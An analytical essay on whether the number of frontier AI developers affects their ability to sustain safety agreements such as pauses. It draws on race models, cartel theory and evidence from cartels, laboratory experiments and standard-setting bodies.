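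Firms may also be unable to tell whether a rival has cheated. In one version of the game, each firm sees only its own sales, which could fall because of cheating or a slump in demand. To keep colluding, the firms have to fight a price war whenever sales collapse, even if nobody has cheated. If slumps come in more than half of all periods, two firms cannot collude at all. AI developers would face a similar problem if a rival's models suddenly improved during a pace limit, since the cause could be secret training or a good idea.

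Innovation by outsiders can also undermine an agreement. If in each period there is a probability ρ that an outsider invents something that drives all the members out of business, future profits are worth less to the members, and the condition becomes δ(1 − ρ) ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. Even if the members are perfectly patient, five firms cannot sustain an agreement when ρ is above 20 percent, and two firms cannot when it is above 50 percent. If outsiders are only months behind, as estimates of lead time for frontier AI suggest, this risk may matter more than the members' patience. The condition would be easier to meet if outsiders could only catch up with the members, not drive them out of business.

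Ivaldi and colleagues consider the number of firms less important to collusion than entry barriers, how often firms interact, and how much the market depends on innovation. They think collusion is unlikely if any one of these three is unfavourable to it, however few firms there are. A pause or a pace limit is an agreement to restrict research and development, a kind of agreement they think is "very unlikely" because rivals' research is hard to observe, takes a long time and has uncertain results.

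Meeting the threshold also does not ensure that firms will collude. In a repeated game, competing hard in every period is always an equilibrium (a set of choices in which no firm can gain by changing only its own). The theory identifies which agreements could last but does not predict which one, if any, the firms will reach.

### Races in which speed is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that includes physical danger to the participants, which a price cartel does not pose to its members. In it, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own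 success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

Assume that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The cut also makes disaster more likely, but this costs the team something only if it would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n*. The gain and the cost balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is

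1 − μ/(*en*),

or zero if μ is larger than *en*. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, the risk is 50 percent for two teams, 67 percent for three and 80 percent for five. These numbers match the cartel thresholds for a related reason: each extra team shrinks the stake that any one team has in restraint, while the gain from breaking ranks stays the same.

In the model, the effect of adding teams depends on what the teams know. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks and strong ones don't need to. Adding teams then increases the pressure to cut corners but also makes a weak team less likely to win. With enmity (*e*) at 0.5 and μ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, at 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent. With μ at 5, the same change lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent. Nobody has measured μ or *e* for real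 developers, so we can't tell from the model which case applies to them.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader can be more careful the larger its lead over the runner-up. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two rival states and reaches a similar result. When the two are nearly equal, fear that the other will move first can outweigh fear of catastrophe, and a race is then the only stable outcome. Equality helps a cartel hold together, but in these models it makes an unregulated race more dangerous. Evenly matched developers may therefore have the greatest need for an agreement and also the best chance of keeping one.

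*To regulate or not*, a 2019 paper, gives another reason to worry about having more developers. In its model of a race among several teams, a larger group is more likely to contain at least one team that always ignores safety, and that team would then win. For example, if each developer independently had a 10 percent chance of being reckless, the chance of at least one reckless developer would be 19 percent with two developers, 41 percent with five and 57 percent with eight.

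In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) consider how firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving artificial general intelligence to do them more harm than good. Their explanation, as reported by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work, is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

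They find that consolidation improves welfare in only some of the environments they study. Limits on computing power, a commonly proposed safety measure, can backfire when there are few firms, because a firm with more resources may spend more of them on safety.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms rush to deploy when moving first brings a large advantage, but may instead wait for a rival to experiment and reveal the dangers. A race is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

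### What one more lab costs

Gan quantifies the effect of each additional lab. The model behind the 18-month race described earlier depends on the value of a month, *V*, which is how much one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard of catastrophe. If *V* is 1 percent, the hazard falls by 0.01. A lab slows down as long as *V* is above a certain hurdle, so a higher hurdle makes the race faster.

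Under a common rule that binds every lab, the hurdle is simply *r*, the monthly cost of waiting for future profits, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent. For a lab that chooses alone among *N* racing labs, the hurdle is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

The hurdle comes from a lab's choice about whether to speed up enough to finish a month earlier. Speeding up adds danger, but the lab counts only *V*/*N* of it. The lab gains *r* from being paid sooner and κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* from a better chance of beating its rivals. It stops speeding up when the danger it counts equals the total gain, and multiplying both sides by *N* gives the hurdle.

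The first term, *Nr*, is thus the ordinary loss from waiting, multiplied by *N* because each lab ignores most of the danger it creates. In the second term, κ measures how much a head start helps. Gan's value is 0.075, so being a year ahead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. Each lab has *N* − 1 rivals to take the prize from, and π is the share of the labs' total value that only the winner gets. Gan assumes that the prize is worth three times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins, which makes π one half when there are three labs.

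For three labs, the first term is 0.75 percent a month and the second, which comes from the contest to win, is 7.5 percent. Together they are about 8.3 percent, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

The table gives the results for different numbers of labs. Gan reports the hurdles for two, three and four labs in the main version of the model. The other hurdles follow from the same formulas and inputs. Research cannot exceed 95 percent of a lab's compute because 5 percent always goes to safety.

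| Labs | Hurdle, % a month | Share of compute for capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe | Hurdle if each lab adds its own danger, % a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% | 7.5 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18.0 | 75% | 8.3 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% | 8.0 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% | 7.5 |

In the main version, going from three labs to two lowers the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, and going from three to four raises it by 6. A fifth lab changes nothing because four labs are already racing as fast as they can.

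The main version fixes the danger of the whole industry at a given research share, so a new lab divides that danger among more firms. The last column instead assumes that each new lab brings its own danger, which may be more natural since each trains its own models. The contest then adds most to the hurdle when there are three labs, and with five the hurdle is back to where it was with two. Each lab may therefore do less research as others join. The total danger still rises with every lab in the cases Gan calculated, up to five, because there are more labs to cause a disaster. The number of developers predicts the same direction of risk in both versions, but not how hard each developer will race.

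In Gan's model, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule would. If one of three labs cuts its research to the level the rule would set, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the improvement if the rule bound all three. Milder restraint does about as badly. A lab that cuts its research to 10 percent achieves 30 percent of what a common rule at that level would.

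Whether rivals respond to one lab's restraint by slowing down can depend on how many labs there are. In Gan's model, a lab's small cut makes its rivals slow down only if the prize, measured in multiples of what each lab would keep anyway, is larger than *N*(*N* − 2). With a prize of three times that value, two labs reinforce each other's restraint, three labs are exactly at the boundary, and four labs would respond by speeding up if they had any room to do so. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic, since in their model rivals slow down when one firm can credibly commit to caution. One lab's restraint is therefore more likely to slow its rivals in a field of two than in a field of four, although this also depends on the size of the prize.

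### What the model implies for the White House accord

The accord's safety controls and audits don't change any term in the hurdle, so in Gan's model the signatories would race as fast as before. Even if every lab had to spend five times as much of its compute on safety, the chance of catastrophe would stay above one half, as noted earlier. If audits made safety research 25 percent more productive and the labs kept their speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs would respond to the lower danger by raising their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 66 percent.

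This argument is about incentives, and the model does not measure how well monitoring and oversight work. An audit that caught a dangerous AI system before release could do a great deal of good that the model leaves out. An unenforced promise by the signatories to go slower would fail in the model, because each lab would still gain by breaking it.

### How much rests on assumed numbers

Gan proves that the hurdle rises with the number of labs for any values of the prize and the other inputs, provided that the number of labs doesn't affect the industry's total danger at a given research share. The percentages, however, depend on Gan's assumptions. Gan borrowed the 75 percent chance of catastrophe and assumed that racing labs put half their compute into research. Gan then chose κ to make the model produce that share, so the fit isn't evidence that labs race this hard.

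When Gan starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead, the three-lab hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month, about 7 times the common rule's hurdle, down from 33 times. The common rule then lowers the risk by 21 percentage points rather than 69. Below a chance of about 12 percent, no value of κ can reproduce the assumed race. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, so this calibration would not work at the risk levels many experts estimate.

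Other inputs matter as much as the number of labs. Halving κ, so that a head start counts for less, cuts the chance of catastrophe for three labs to 49 percent, a bigger improvement than removing one lab. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and any number of labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real open-source releases fall short of this because developers publish late and keep some research private, and the findings also reach foreign rivals. A concentration measure does not capture any of these differences in the value of winning.

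### Two firms, three outcomes

The clearest evidence that the number of developers is not enough to predict whether they can coordinate comes from a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which that number is fixed at two. Each firm can develop at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g* below 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm's capability does not exceed safety knowledge. Once it does, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and falls at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

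The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which summarises how dangerous it is to race. The firms race when the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), hold back when it is above (1 − *g*)α, and may do either in between.

The lower cutoff reflects what the two firms give up by slowing down together. Each slows by 1 − *g*, but because each firm's progress hurts the other, profit growth falls by only α − β per unit of speed lost. A firm that slows down alone gives up its own progress without its rival slowing in return, so the danger must be greater for slowing to be worthwhile. The gap between the cutoffs is therefore larger when each firm's progress does more harm to the other's profits.

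In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, between the two. Two firms that start level would earn about 0.40 per unit of their initial profit by pacing together and 0.34 by racing. But a firm slightly ahead earns 0.3396 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, and 0.3448 if it races too. Slowing down first reduces its profit by only about 1.5 percent, but that is enough to deter a firm that expects its rival to keep racing.

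Restraint is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster, the danger is greater and firms are more patient. Market shares don't measure any of these factors, so for the same two firms with an HHI of 5,000, the model can predict a race, predict a standstill or leave the outcome open. The model's parameters are illustrative, and developers disagree about the most important one, the danger, so two real firms might not agree on which case they are in.

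Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deploying them. A firm that secretly races during a delay of *L* builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can respond. If *g* is one half, a six-month delay gives it a lead worth three months of work at full speed. The firms can hold back whatever the delay if the danger is high enough, only up to some maximum delay if it is moderate, and not at any delay if it is low. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would help by shortening the delay.

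By contrast, Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because their teams choose once and cannot respond to one another, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch and react. Information about rivals helps firms enforce restraint, but when there is no prospect of restraint, a team mostly learns from it how close the competition is.

### How a safety agreement differs from a cartel

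A member of a price cartel always gains in the short run by undercutting the others, but an AI developer that speeds up also raises its own risk of ruin. If the danger is high enough, it may hold back without any agreement. Slow progress by a few cautious developers would then look like successful coordination, even though each was only protecting itself.

The shared danger doesn't guarantee caution, because each developer suffers a catastrophe whether it or a rival causes it. If a developer expects the same ruin whatever it does, the size of that ruin doesn't affect its choice. *The Suicide Region* (Tan 2025) argues that a race stops only when developers bear the losses from ruin privately, and calculates how much legal liability that would take. In Gan's model, the loss still affects each developer's choice because its own speed adds to the danger, but the developer takes less of the loss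 into account as the number of developers grows. Unlike in a price cartel, where there is no self-restraint to weaken, larger numbers therefore weaken self-restraint as well as agreements.

Punishment also works differently. Cartel members punish a cheat with a price war, which costs them money, whereas developers would do it by racing again, which endangers everyone, including themselves. Fudenberg and Koh find that this threat is credible at moderate levels of danger, where racing is a sensible response to a rival that races. The threat may not be credible at high levels of danger, but there firms have enough reason to hold back without it.

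Developers may also be unable to close a lead that a rival gains by cheating. Ivaldi and colleagues describe a comparable problem with factories. When firms agree not to build, one firm can cheat by finishing a plant, and the others cannot undo it. The economist K.-U. Kühn showed that such agreements cannot hold if demand is constant and plants never wear out. They can become possible if demand grows or plants wear out quickly, because firms then have to keep building, which gives the others further chances to retaliate. Similarly, if a lead gained by cheating in AI fades before it decides the race, five developers may be able to police one another much as five cartel members would, but if the lead lasts, even two may not be able to.

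## What does the evidence on cartels show?

In theory, each extra firm makes an agreement harder to keep. Price-fixing cartels are the best place to check this, because economists have studied them for decades and courts have documented hundreds. Stigler (1964), who shaped much of this research, accepted that large numbers of firms cannot collude and argued that the difficulty lies in getting the information members need to police one another. Most convicted cartels had few members, as the theory predicts, but the small ones did not last longer than the large ones.

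### How many members convicted cartels had

Hay and Kelley (1974), in *An Empirical Survey of Price Fixing Conspiracies*, examined 65 cases that the US Department of Justice won or settled between 1963 and 1972. The median conspiracy had seven members, and 79 percent had about ten or fewer. The mean was 7.25, excluding four cases with 50 or more conspirators. In another study of American price-fixing cases, Arthur Fraas and Douglas Greer (1977) found a median of eight members and a mean of 16.7, which a few very large conspiracies pulled up. Richard Posner, whose records ran from 1890 to 1969, found a median of between six and ten. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, brought these figures together with dozens of other studies.

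Comparisons between industries that had cartels and industries in general give little support to the usual view that concentration makes collusion easier. Such comparisons are needed because a median of seven or eight members could mean that collusion suits small groups or just that most markets have few firms. One study covered 545 export cartels that Japan allowed between 1960 and 1970. The market share of the four largest firms (CR4) averaged 59.5 percent in their industries, slightly less than the 62.7 percent for Japanese manufacturing as a whole. There were export cartels in both cotton textiles, with a CR4 of 10 percent, and aluminium ingots, with 100 percent. Andrew Dick studied the export cartels that an American law exempted from antitrust and found that they formed more often in industries with low concentration.

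### How long cartels lasted

Cartels are fairly durable. Across the studies in Levenstein and Suslow's 2006 review, their average lifetimes range from 3.7 to 10 years. Many collapse within a year, while others last for five or ten years, or even decades. The number of members does not explain this difference. In Posner's cases, 52 percent of the conspiracies with ten or fewer members lasted at least six years, compared with 64 percent of the larger ones.

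Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, made a more careful test with 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels had 2 to 35 members, with an average of 7.4, and lasted 8.1 years on average. Most operated in concentrated industries, where the average CR4 was 75 percent. Levenstein and Suslow estimated how a cartel's features changed its chance of breaking up in each year of its life. They separated break-ups caused by the authorities from "natural death", which covers cheating, disputes, outside competition and a member's decision to confess in return for leniency.

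Neither the number of members nor the concentration of the industry had a significant effect on either kind of ending. The authors add that every earlier study of this type also found that the number of members had no effect. This is slightly overstated, because cartels with more members lasted significantly longer in Dick's sample. Half of the cartels in the present study's sample were in industries with a CR4 of 80 percent or more, so it provides little evidence about industries with many small firms.

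Coverage, the share of the market that a cartel's members control, has a better record of predicting how long cartels last. Dick, Jaime Marquez and Suslow each studied older cartels and found that they lasted longer when their members controlled more of the market. The study of 81 cartels could not test this, because nearly all of those cartels included every major firm. Marquez also found that cartels lasted longer when output was more concentrated among their members, as measured by the HHI. Concentration among members may therefore help a cartel last even if concentration across the industry does not.

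Concentration may also affect a cartel's profits and prices more than how long it lasts. In separate studies of international cartels, Paul Eckbo and James Griffin found that profits rose with industry concentration and with the cartel's market share. Cartels also raised prices more when they had few members, with similar sizes and costs. Some cartels existed on paper for years with little effect on prices, so a cartel's long life is weak evidence that it worked.

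The largest of these data sets with recent cases covers more than 500 cartels that the United States prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. In *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow found that these cartels broke up more often when real interest rates were high, which fits the theory's claim that collusion requires patience. Among the 81 international cartels, market interest rates made no difference, but a cartel was more likely to collapse if a member earned too little to cover its interest payments.

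### What the samples leave out

Nearly all these studies count only cartels that somebody recorded, and many count only those that prosecutors caught. A large cartel may be easier to catch, since more people know about it and a trade association may keep minutes of its meetings. A few firms in a concentrated market may not need a cartel, because they can keep prices high by watching each other and declining to undercut. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it leaves no court record because it is generally legal.

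An invented example shows how much this could distort the evidence. Suppose there are 100 industries with three firms each and 100 with twelve. All the three-firm industries keep prices high, 70 through tacit collusion and 30 through cartels. Only 30 of the twelve-firm industries do so, all through cartels. A researcher who works from court records finds 30 cartels in each group and concludes that the number of firms doesn't matter, even though the three-firm industries colluded more than three times as often.

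Studies of how long cartels last have a related problem. Twelve firms that manage to form a cartel probably have some unusual advantage, such as a strong trade association or long acquaintance, which may also help the cartel last. So the finding that large cartels survive as long as small ones doesn't show that twelve firms picked at random could coordinate as well as three.

Britain's records avoid part of the problem because firms there registered their agreements under a 1956 law. George Symeonidis used them to compare 71 industries that had registered cartels with 80 that competed. Cartels were more common in more concentrated industries up to a point, beyond which they became less common. Symeonidis suggests that the most concentrated industries have firms of very different sizes, which find it harder to agree. Alternatively, these industries may have had so few firms that they could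 collude tacitly, without a cartel. We cannot tell from the register whether very high concentration makes coordination harder or easier.

Collusion can also change concentration. High prices keep inefficient firms in business, so a successful cartel may leave its industry with more firms than it would otherwise have had.

### Where a regulator expects tacit collusion

Competition authorities also have to consider the risk of tacit collusion when they review mergers. *Tacit collusion, firm asymmetries and numbers* (Davies, Olczak and Coles, 2010) examines 2,425 European merger decisions from 1990 to 2004 and identifies 62 mergers, affecting 386 separate markets, in which the European Commission seriously considered this risk. The Commission intervened in 44 of the markets because it feared tacit collusion, and in another 74 because a single firm would have become dominant. It left the remaining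 268 alone.

The European Commission objected to mergers on grounds of tacit collusion only when the merger would have left a market with no more than two major firms. The one exception was the tour operators' merger behind the Airtours test. Davies and colleagues could predict 80 percent of the Commission's decisions from the combined market share of the two largest firms and the ratio of the second firm's share to the first's. They left out markets where the Commission had already dismissed the danger for another reason, such as easy entry. The Commission was more likely to intervene when the two leaders had a larger combined share, and it feared collusion if they were similar in size and dominance if they were not.

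The HHI blurs this distinction, because a market split equally between two firms scores 5,000, the same as a market where one firm holds two thirds and two others hold one sixth each.

By the Commission's standard, the leading AI developers are poor candidates for tacit coordination. *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers* (Davies and Olczak, 2008) shows that the Commission's worries about collusion were concentrated in markets where the second-largest firm was at least as big as all the smaller firms combined. Among the five leading American developers, the second-largest, Google DeepMind, used about 26 percent of the group's compute at the end of 2025, while the three below it used 46 percent. However, the Commission's decisions are only evidence of what a regulator believed, and its beliefs changed. In the three years after 2004, 13 mergers met similar criteria and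 affected 274 markets, and the Commission cited coordination as a reason to intervene in only two of them.

### Markets in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments avoid the selection problem because the experimenter chooses the number of firms and observes every market, including those where collusion fails. Volunteers, often students, act as firms, choosing prices or quantities over many rounds. *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler, 2004) pooled 19 earlier experiments with two to five identical firms whose players could not communicate. It compared each market's output with the amount firms would produce if each maximized its own profit in a single round. Lower output is a sign of collusion.

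On average, output fell below the competitive prediction only in markets with two firms. In the paper's own experiments, pairs sometimes colluded, groups of three came close to that prediction, and groups of four or more never colluded.

Inequality between firms also makes collusion harder in the laboratory. In a 2008 experiment, Miguel Fonseca and Normann set up markets of two or three firms with equal or unequal production capacity. Average prices were highest with two equal firms, followed by two unequal firms, three equal firms and three unequal firms. A measure based on the HHI would have predicted the highest prices with two unequal firms.

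These experiments don't show why small groups collude more, because in most of them changing the number of firms also changes the payoffs. Each member of a small group gets a larger share of the gains from collusion. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* (2021) held the incentive to collude constant as the group grew and found that the number of firms had no direct effect on average output or profit. If that result is right, a count of firms is mostly a proxy for what each firm would gain by breaking the agreement. The count would then be uninformative about an agreement with different payoffs, such as a pause in AI development.

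The ability to talk also matters a great deal. In another experiment, published in 2012, Fonseca and Normann compared markets of two, four, six and eight firms with and without communication. Talking raised profits at every group size, and most in mid-sized groups. Presumably pairs gained less because they could often collude without talking, while the largest groups found it hard to agree even when they could talk. Many groups kept colluding after the experimenters ended communication.

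Court records are consistent with this. According to Davies and Olczak, prosecuted cartels have six members on average, often with very unequal market shares, whereas tacit collusion seems largely confined to pairs of similar firms. An agreement on AI safety would be explicit, so cartels are a better guide than tacit collusion to how many developers could take part. The laboratory results apply more directly to restraint without an agreement, and they suggest that five developers would struggle to hold back by watching one another. Even this is uncertain because, as Davies and Olczak point out, students who play for small prizes cannot build the trust and familiarity that executives acquire over years.

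### How large cartels held together

Cartels with many members almost always had an organisation supporting them. In their 2006 review, Levenstein and Suslow found that among international cartels prosecuted in the 1990s, an industry association or a government played a key role whenever there were more than about half a dozen members. Associations were involved in about a third of the American conspiracies studied by Hay and Kelley and by Fraas and Greer. They were even more common in Britain, where only about 30 of 394 industries appear to have had cartels without an association.

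Sweden's brewers are an extreme case, with a cartel that had between 23 and 193 members at various times. After a decade of mostly unsuccessful talks, they set up a cartel in 1894 with better means of control than its predecessors. In 1906 they formed another, which lasted fifty years. The historian Torbjörn Lundqvist credits its success to the lessons of earlier failures and to a stronger brewers' association.

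One of the main tasks of cartel organisations was to collect information. Four fifths of the 81 cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's 2010 study exchanged figures on sales, production or prices. Some did so through an intermediary. Most producers in the European cartonboard cartel regularly reported their orders, output, sales and spare capacity to Fides, a trust company in Zurich, which sent back combined figures. Members could then compare their own position with the industry's, while Fides was supposed to keep the individual reports anonymous.

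Many cartels also agreed in advance on what to do when a member sold too much. In the vitamin A cartel, a producer that was well ahead of its quota at the end of the year had to buy vitamins from the producers that had fallen short. This reduced the gain from overselling, and members did not have to work out whether the producer had cheated or been lucky. A third of the 81 cartels had a rule of this kind, and those cartels were significantly less likely to collapse on their own.

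By contrast, the 19 percent of cartels that punished a member for breaking the agreement were significantly more likely to collapse. The rarity of punishment is consistent with the standard theory that the threat of a price war holds a cartel together, since a threat that works need not be carried out. But the collapses suggest that cartels rarely recover their stability by carrying out the threat. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because firms that trust each other find it easier to agree on compensation, and firms that are already quarrelling are more likely to start a price war.

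Cartels with an active trade association were less likely to collapse on their own but more likely to get caught, probably because associations leave written evidence. Levenstein and Suslow therefore argue that concentration matters more where the law restricts associations, since a few firms can coordinate without one but dozens cannot. Whether AI developers can work openly through a body such as the Frontier Model Forum depends partly on competition law. If they can, the number of developers should matter less than it does for a secret cartel.

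### What brought cartels down

The table shows what ended the cartels in four samples. The last sample is a set of detailed case studies that Levenstein and Suslow assembled in 2006. Griffin attributed the end of some cartels to more than one cause, so the figures in that row add up to more than 100 percent.

| Sample | Cartels | Cheating or disagreement among members | Entry or substitute products | War and other outside shocks | Antitrust action |
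|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eckbo, 1819–1964 | 23 | 44% | 26% | 30% | – |
| Griffin, 1888–1984 | 54 | 33% | 33% | 50%, including antitrust | – |
| Suslow, 1920–1939 | 71 | 24% | 16% | 42% | 18% |
| Case studies | 50 | about a third | just over a third | 15%, wars only | just over 10% |

Secret cheating, the central problem in the theory, ended fewer than a tenth of the cartels in the case studies, while open disputes about how to share the gains ended about a quarter. Of the 81 more recent cartels, only six broke up mainly because of cheating. Many others tolerated a little cheating for years.

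Entry was a more serious threat, because a cartel's high prices attract new producers. Chinese manufacturers raised their share of the world market for vitamin B6 from 3 percent in 1991 to 48 percent in 1993, and by the first half of 1994 the cartel's members had decided to end their agreement. American salt producers tried repeatedly to fix prices in the nineteenth century, but they could not keep newcomers out, and each attempt failed within a year or two.

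Some cartels failed because a maverick, a firm already in the industry, refused to go along. In 1990 a cartel in aluminium phosphide lasted only eleven months because a major producer would not raise its prices. Monsanto refused to join the cartel in methionine, a feed additive, because it had developed a liquid version that it rightly believed could compete with the members' products.

Rhône-Poulenc, a French chemical company, belonged to both the methionine cartel and a cartel in another chemical, methylglucamine. When the authorities charged it over a third cartel, in vitamins, it confessed to the methionine cartel in return for leniency but did not mention methylglucamine. The growth of Monsanto, which was outside the methionine cartel, had left that cartel with little influence on prices. The two members of the methylglucamine cartel controlled the whole world market and still profited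 from their agreement. Rhône-Poulenc faced the same kind of legal risk over both agreements, but gave up only the one with a strong outside competitor.

Mavericks can also make concentration look more important than it is. The economist Jonathan Baker points out that when a more cooperative firm buys a maverick, concentration rises and collusion becomes easier at the same time. Someone who tracks only the HHI would attribute the collusion to the higher index rather than to the loss of the maverick.

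More than a third of the 81 cartels tried to exclude outsiders by refusing to license technology, buying new entrants or cutting prices in the markets where an entrant sold. These cartels seem to have been somewhat less likely to break up, but the tactics could backfire. A European cartel of pipe makers tried to drive a Swedish competitor, Powerpipe, out of business, and Powerpipe's complaint to the European Commission led to the end of the cartel.

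### From prices to pauses

Explicit agreements among five or six firms are not unusual, and cartels of that size have often lasted for years. For AI developers, which firms refuse to join may matter more than how many agree. Meta refused to join a slowdown in 2026, and the methionine cartel shows how much a single large firm outside an agreement can weaken it. Outside competitors could also undermine a pause quickly. Vitamin producers in China took about two years to undermine their rivals' cartel, and the best AI developers outside an American agreement may be only months behind.

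Developers could copy some of the cartels' methods. Outside evaluators who work inside several developers could help monitor a pause, as Fides did for the cartonboard cartel, by checking confidential data and reporting only whether members had kept to the terms. Compensation is harder to copy. A vitamin producer could make up for overselling by buying its rivals' vitamins, but a developer cannot give back a lead. The nearest equivalent would be to share the findings from the forbidden work with the other members, which would remove the advantage but not any danger the work had created.

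The biggest difference between a price cartel and a pause in AI development is that fixing prices is profitable almost at once. On average, the cartels in Griffin's sample charged 45 percent more than their marginal cost, which is the cost of producing one more unit. This extra income gives every member a reason to join and something to lose if the agreement fails. A pause might save its members some of the cost of training new models, but its main benefit is a lower risk of a disaster that may never happen. Each member also receives that benefit if the others pause and it does not. A pause among five developers would therefore probably be more fragile than a price cartel among five firms, unless the members saw the danger as both large and close.

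Financial pressure could make this worse. Cartels tended to collapse when a member could not cover its interest payments, because a firm in trouble cannot wait for future gains. Anthropic was still making losses in late 2026 and had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing and infrastructure. Developers may be able to raise money from investors as long as they appear to be growing, but a long pause could put that in doubt.

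Successful cartels also had time to learn. Many failed, changed their rules and tried again, as the Swedish brewers did for a decade, and a small breach in one year did the others little harm. AI developers could learn in the same way by revising a shared standard or pace limit every few months. A pause meant to prevent one dangerous capability would leave them less room for error, because a single hidden breach could defeat its purpose.

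## What does the record of industry standards show?

Rivals write industry standards in the open, whereas modern cartels mostly work in secret, so standards offer a second test of whether a few firms coordinate better than many. How widely the results apply depends on the kind of standard, because a firm that ignores a common format tends to lose customers but may lose none by ignoring a safety rule.

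The number of firms affects the two kinds of standard in opposite ways. Suppose following a standard costs a firm *c*. If the standard makes products compatible, the firm gains *b* for each of the *m* other firms already using it, so it benefits from adopting when *bm* is greater than *c*. Each firm that adopts the standard gives the next one more reason to do so.

Now suppose that the standard is a safety rule, which protects the reputation of an industry of *N* firms. One firm's compliance is worth *v* to the whole industry, but the firm itself receives only *v*/*N*. If *v* is 10 and *c* is 1.5, a firm in an industry of five gets 2 and complies without any enforcement, while a firm in an industry of ten gets 1 and cheats. Inspectors can change this. If they catch a cheat with probability *p* and the penalty is *F*, a firm complies when

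*v*/*N* + *pF* > *c*.

In an industry of a hundred firms, *v*/*N* is only 0.1, so compliance depends almost entirely on inspection and penalties. Their effects multiply, so neither improves compliance without the other. A dominant firm may also help. If it receives 30 percent of the benefit, it gains 3 and complies whatever the others do, which is one reason to expect a high HHI to help a safety standard.

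### Standards that enforce themselves

Firms that all want a common standard may still disagree on which one. Robert Axelrod and colleagues (1995), in *Coalition Formation in Standard-Setting Alliances*, studied nine computer companies that in 1988 had to choose between two alliances, each promoting its own version of the UNIX operating system. Their theory assumes that a firm prefers a larger alliance but dislikes sharing one with rivals, especially close ones. It predicts that firms will form alliances in which no single firm would gain by switching sides. The theory predicted the two camps fairly well using only the firms' sizes and rivalries.

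Concentration measures reflect the sizes of firms but not how closely they compete. Suppose four equal firms each gain one point for every partner in an alliance and lose 1.5 for every partner that is a close rival. If the firms form two pairs of close rivals, each gains a net 1.5 points from an alliance of all four, and none wants to leave. If all four are close rivals, each loses a net 1.5 points from the same alliance and would rather stay out. The HHI is 2,500 in both cases. The leading AI developers sell similar models to the same customers, so they look more like the second group.

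The Internet Engineering Task Force writes the protocols that computers use to exchange data over the internet. Twenty-one people came to its first meeting in 1986, and by 2001 its meetings regularly drew more than 2,000, according to *Delay and de jure standardization* (Simcoe, 2006). Anyone could submit a proposal, and a committee could approve it by "rough consensus", meaning the support of well over half of its active participants.

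As the internet became a business, the private sector's share of participants rose from about 50 percent in 1993 to more than 80 percent in 2001. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) tested whether this slowed the committees down. Simcoe compared the Task Force's standards with documents that went through the same review but carried no official endorsement, so nobody had much reason to block them. This made it possible to separate delays caused by commercial conflict from ordinary ones, such as those caused by a slow chair or a difficult technology.

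Between 1993 and 2003, new standards took an average of 774 days to reach agreement, while unendorsed documents took 595. Each extra percentage point of commercial participants on a committee added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to unendorsed documents, so a rise of 30 points added about eight months. The estimate falls to 5.4 days when Simcoe compares only documents from the same committee, and rises to 12.3 when he corrects for controversial proposals that their authors moved off the standards track. The effect was largest for applications and data transport, where the technology was changing fastest and a standard was most likely to threaten a company's product.

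Delay in this case came from what firms stood to win or lose, and adding participants does not necessarily lengthen it. In Simcoe's model, each committee member backs its own technology. As the committee grows, each member becomes less likely to win and has less reason to hold out, so in very large committees the delay approaches its most efficient length. Adding a member to a smaller committee can lengthen or shorten the delay. Difficulty in compensating the losers reliably lengthens it. Standards with academic or non-profit authors took three to six months longer, perhaps because those authors had less to trade.

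The Task Force had no power to enforce its standards and rarely needed it. Despite the growing conflict, it approved more than 1,000 of the standards proposed in those years. Simcoe suggests that similar conflict could cause problems for codes of conduct, but that the bigger problem with codes may be getting firms to comply after they have agreed.

### A safety code without inspectors

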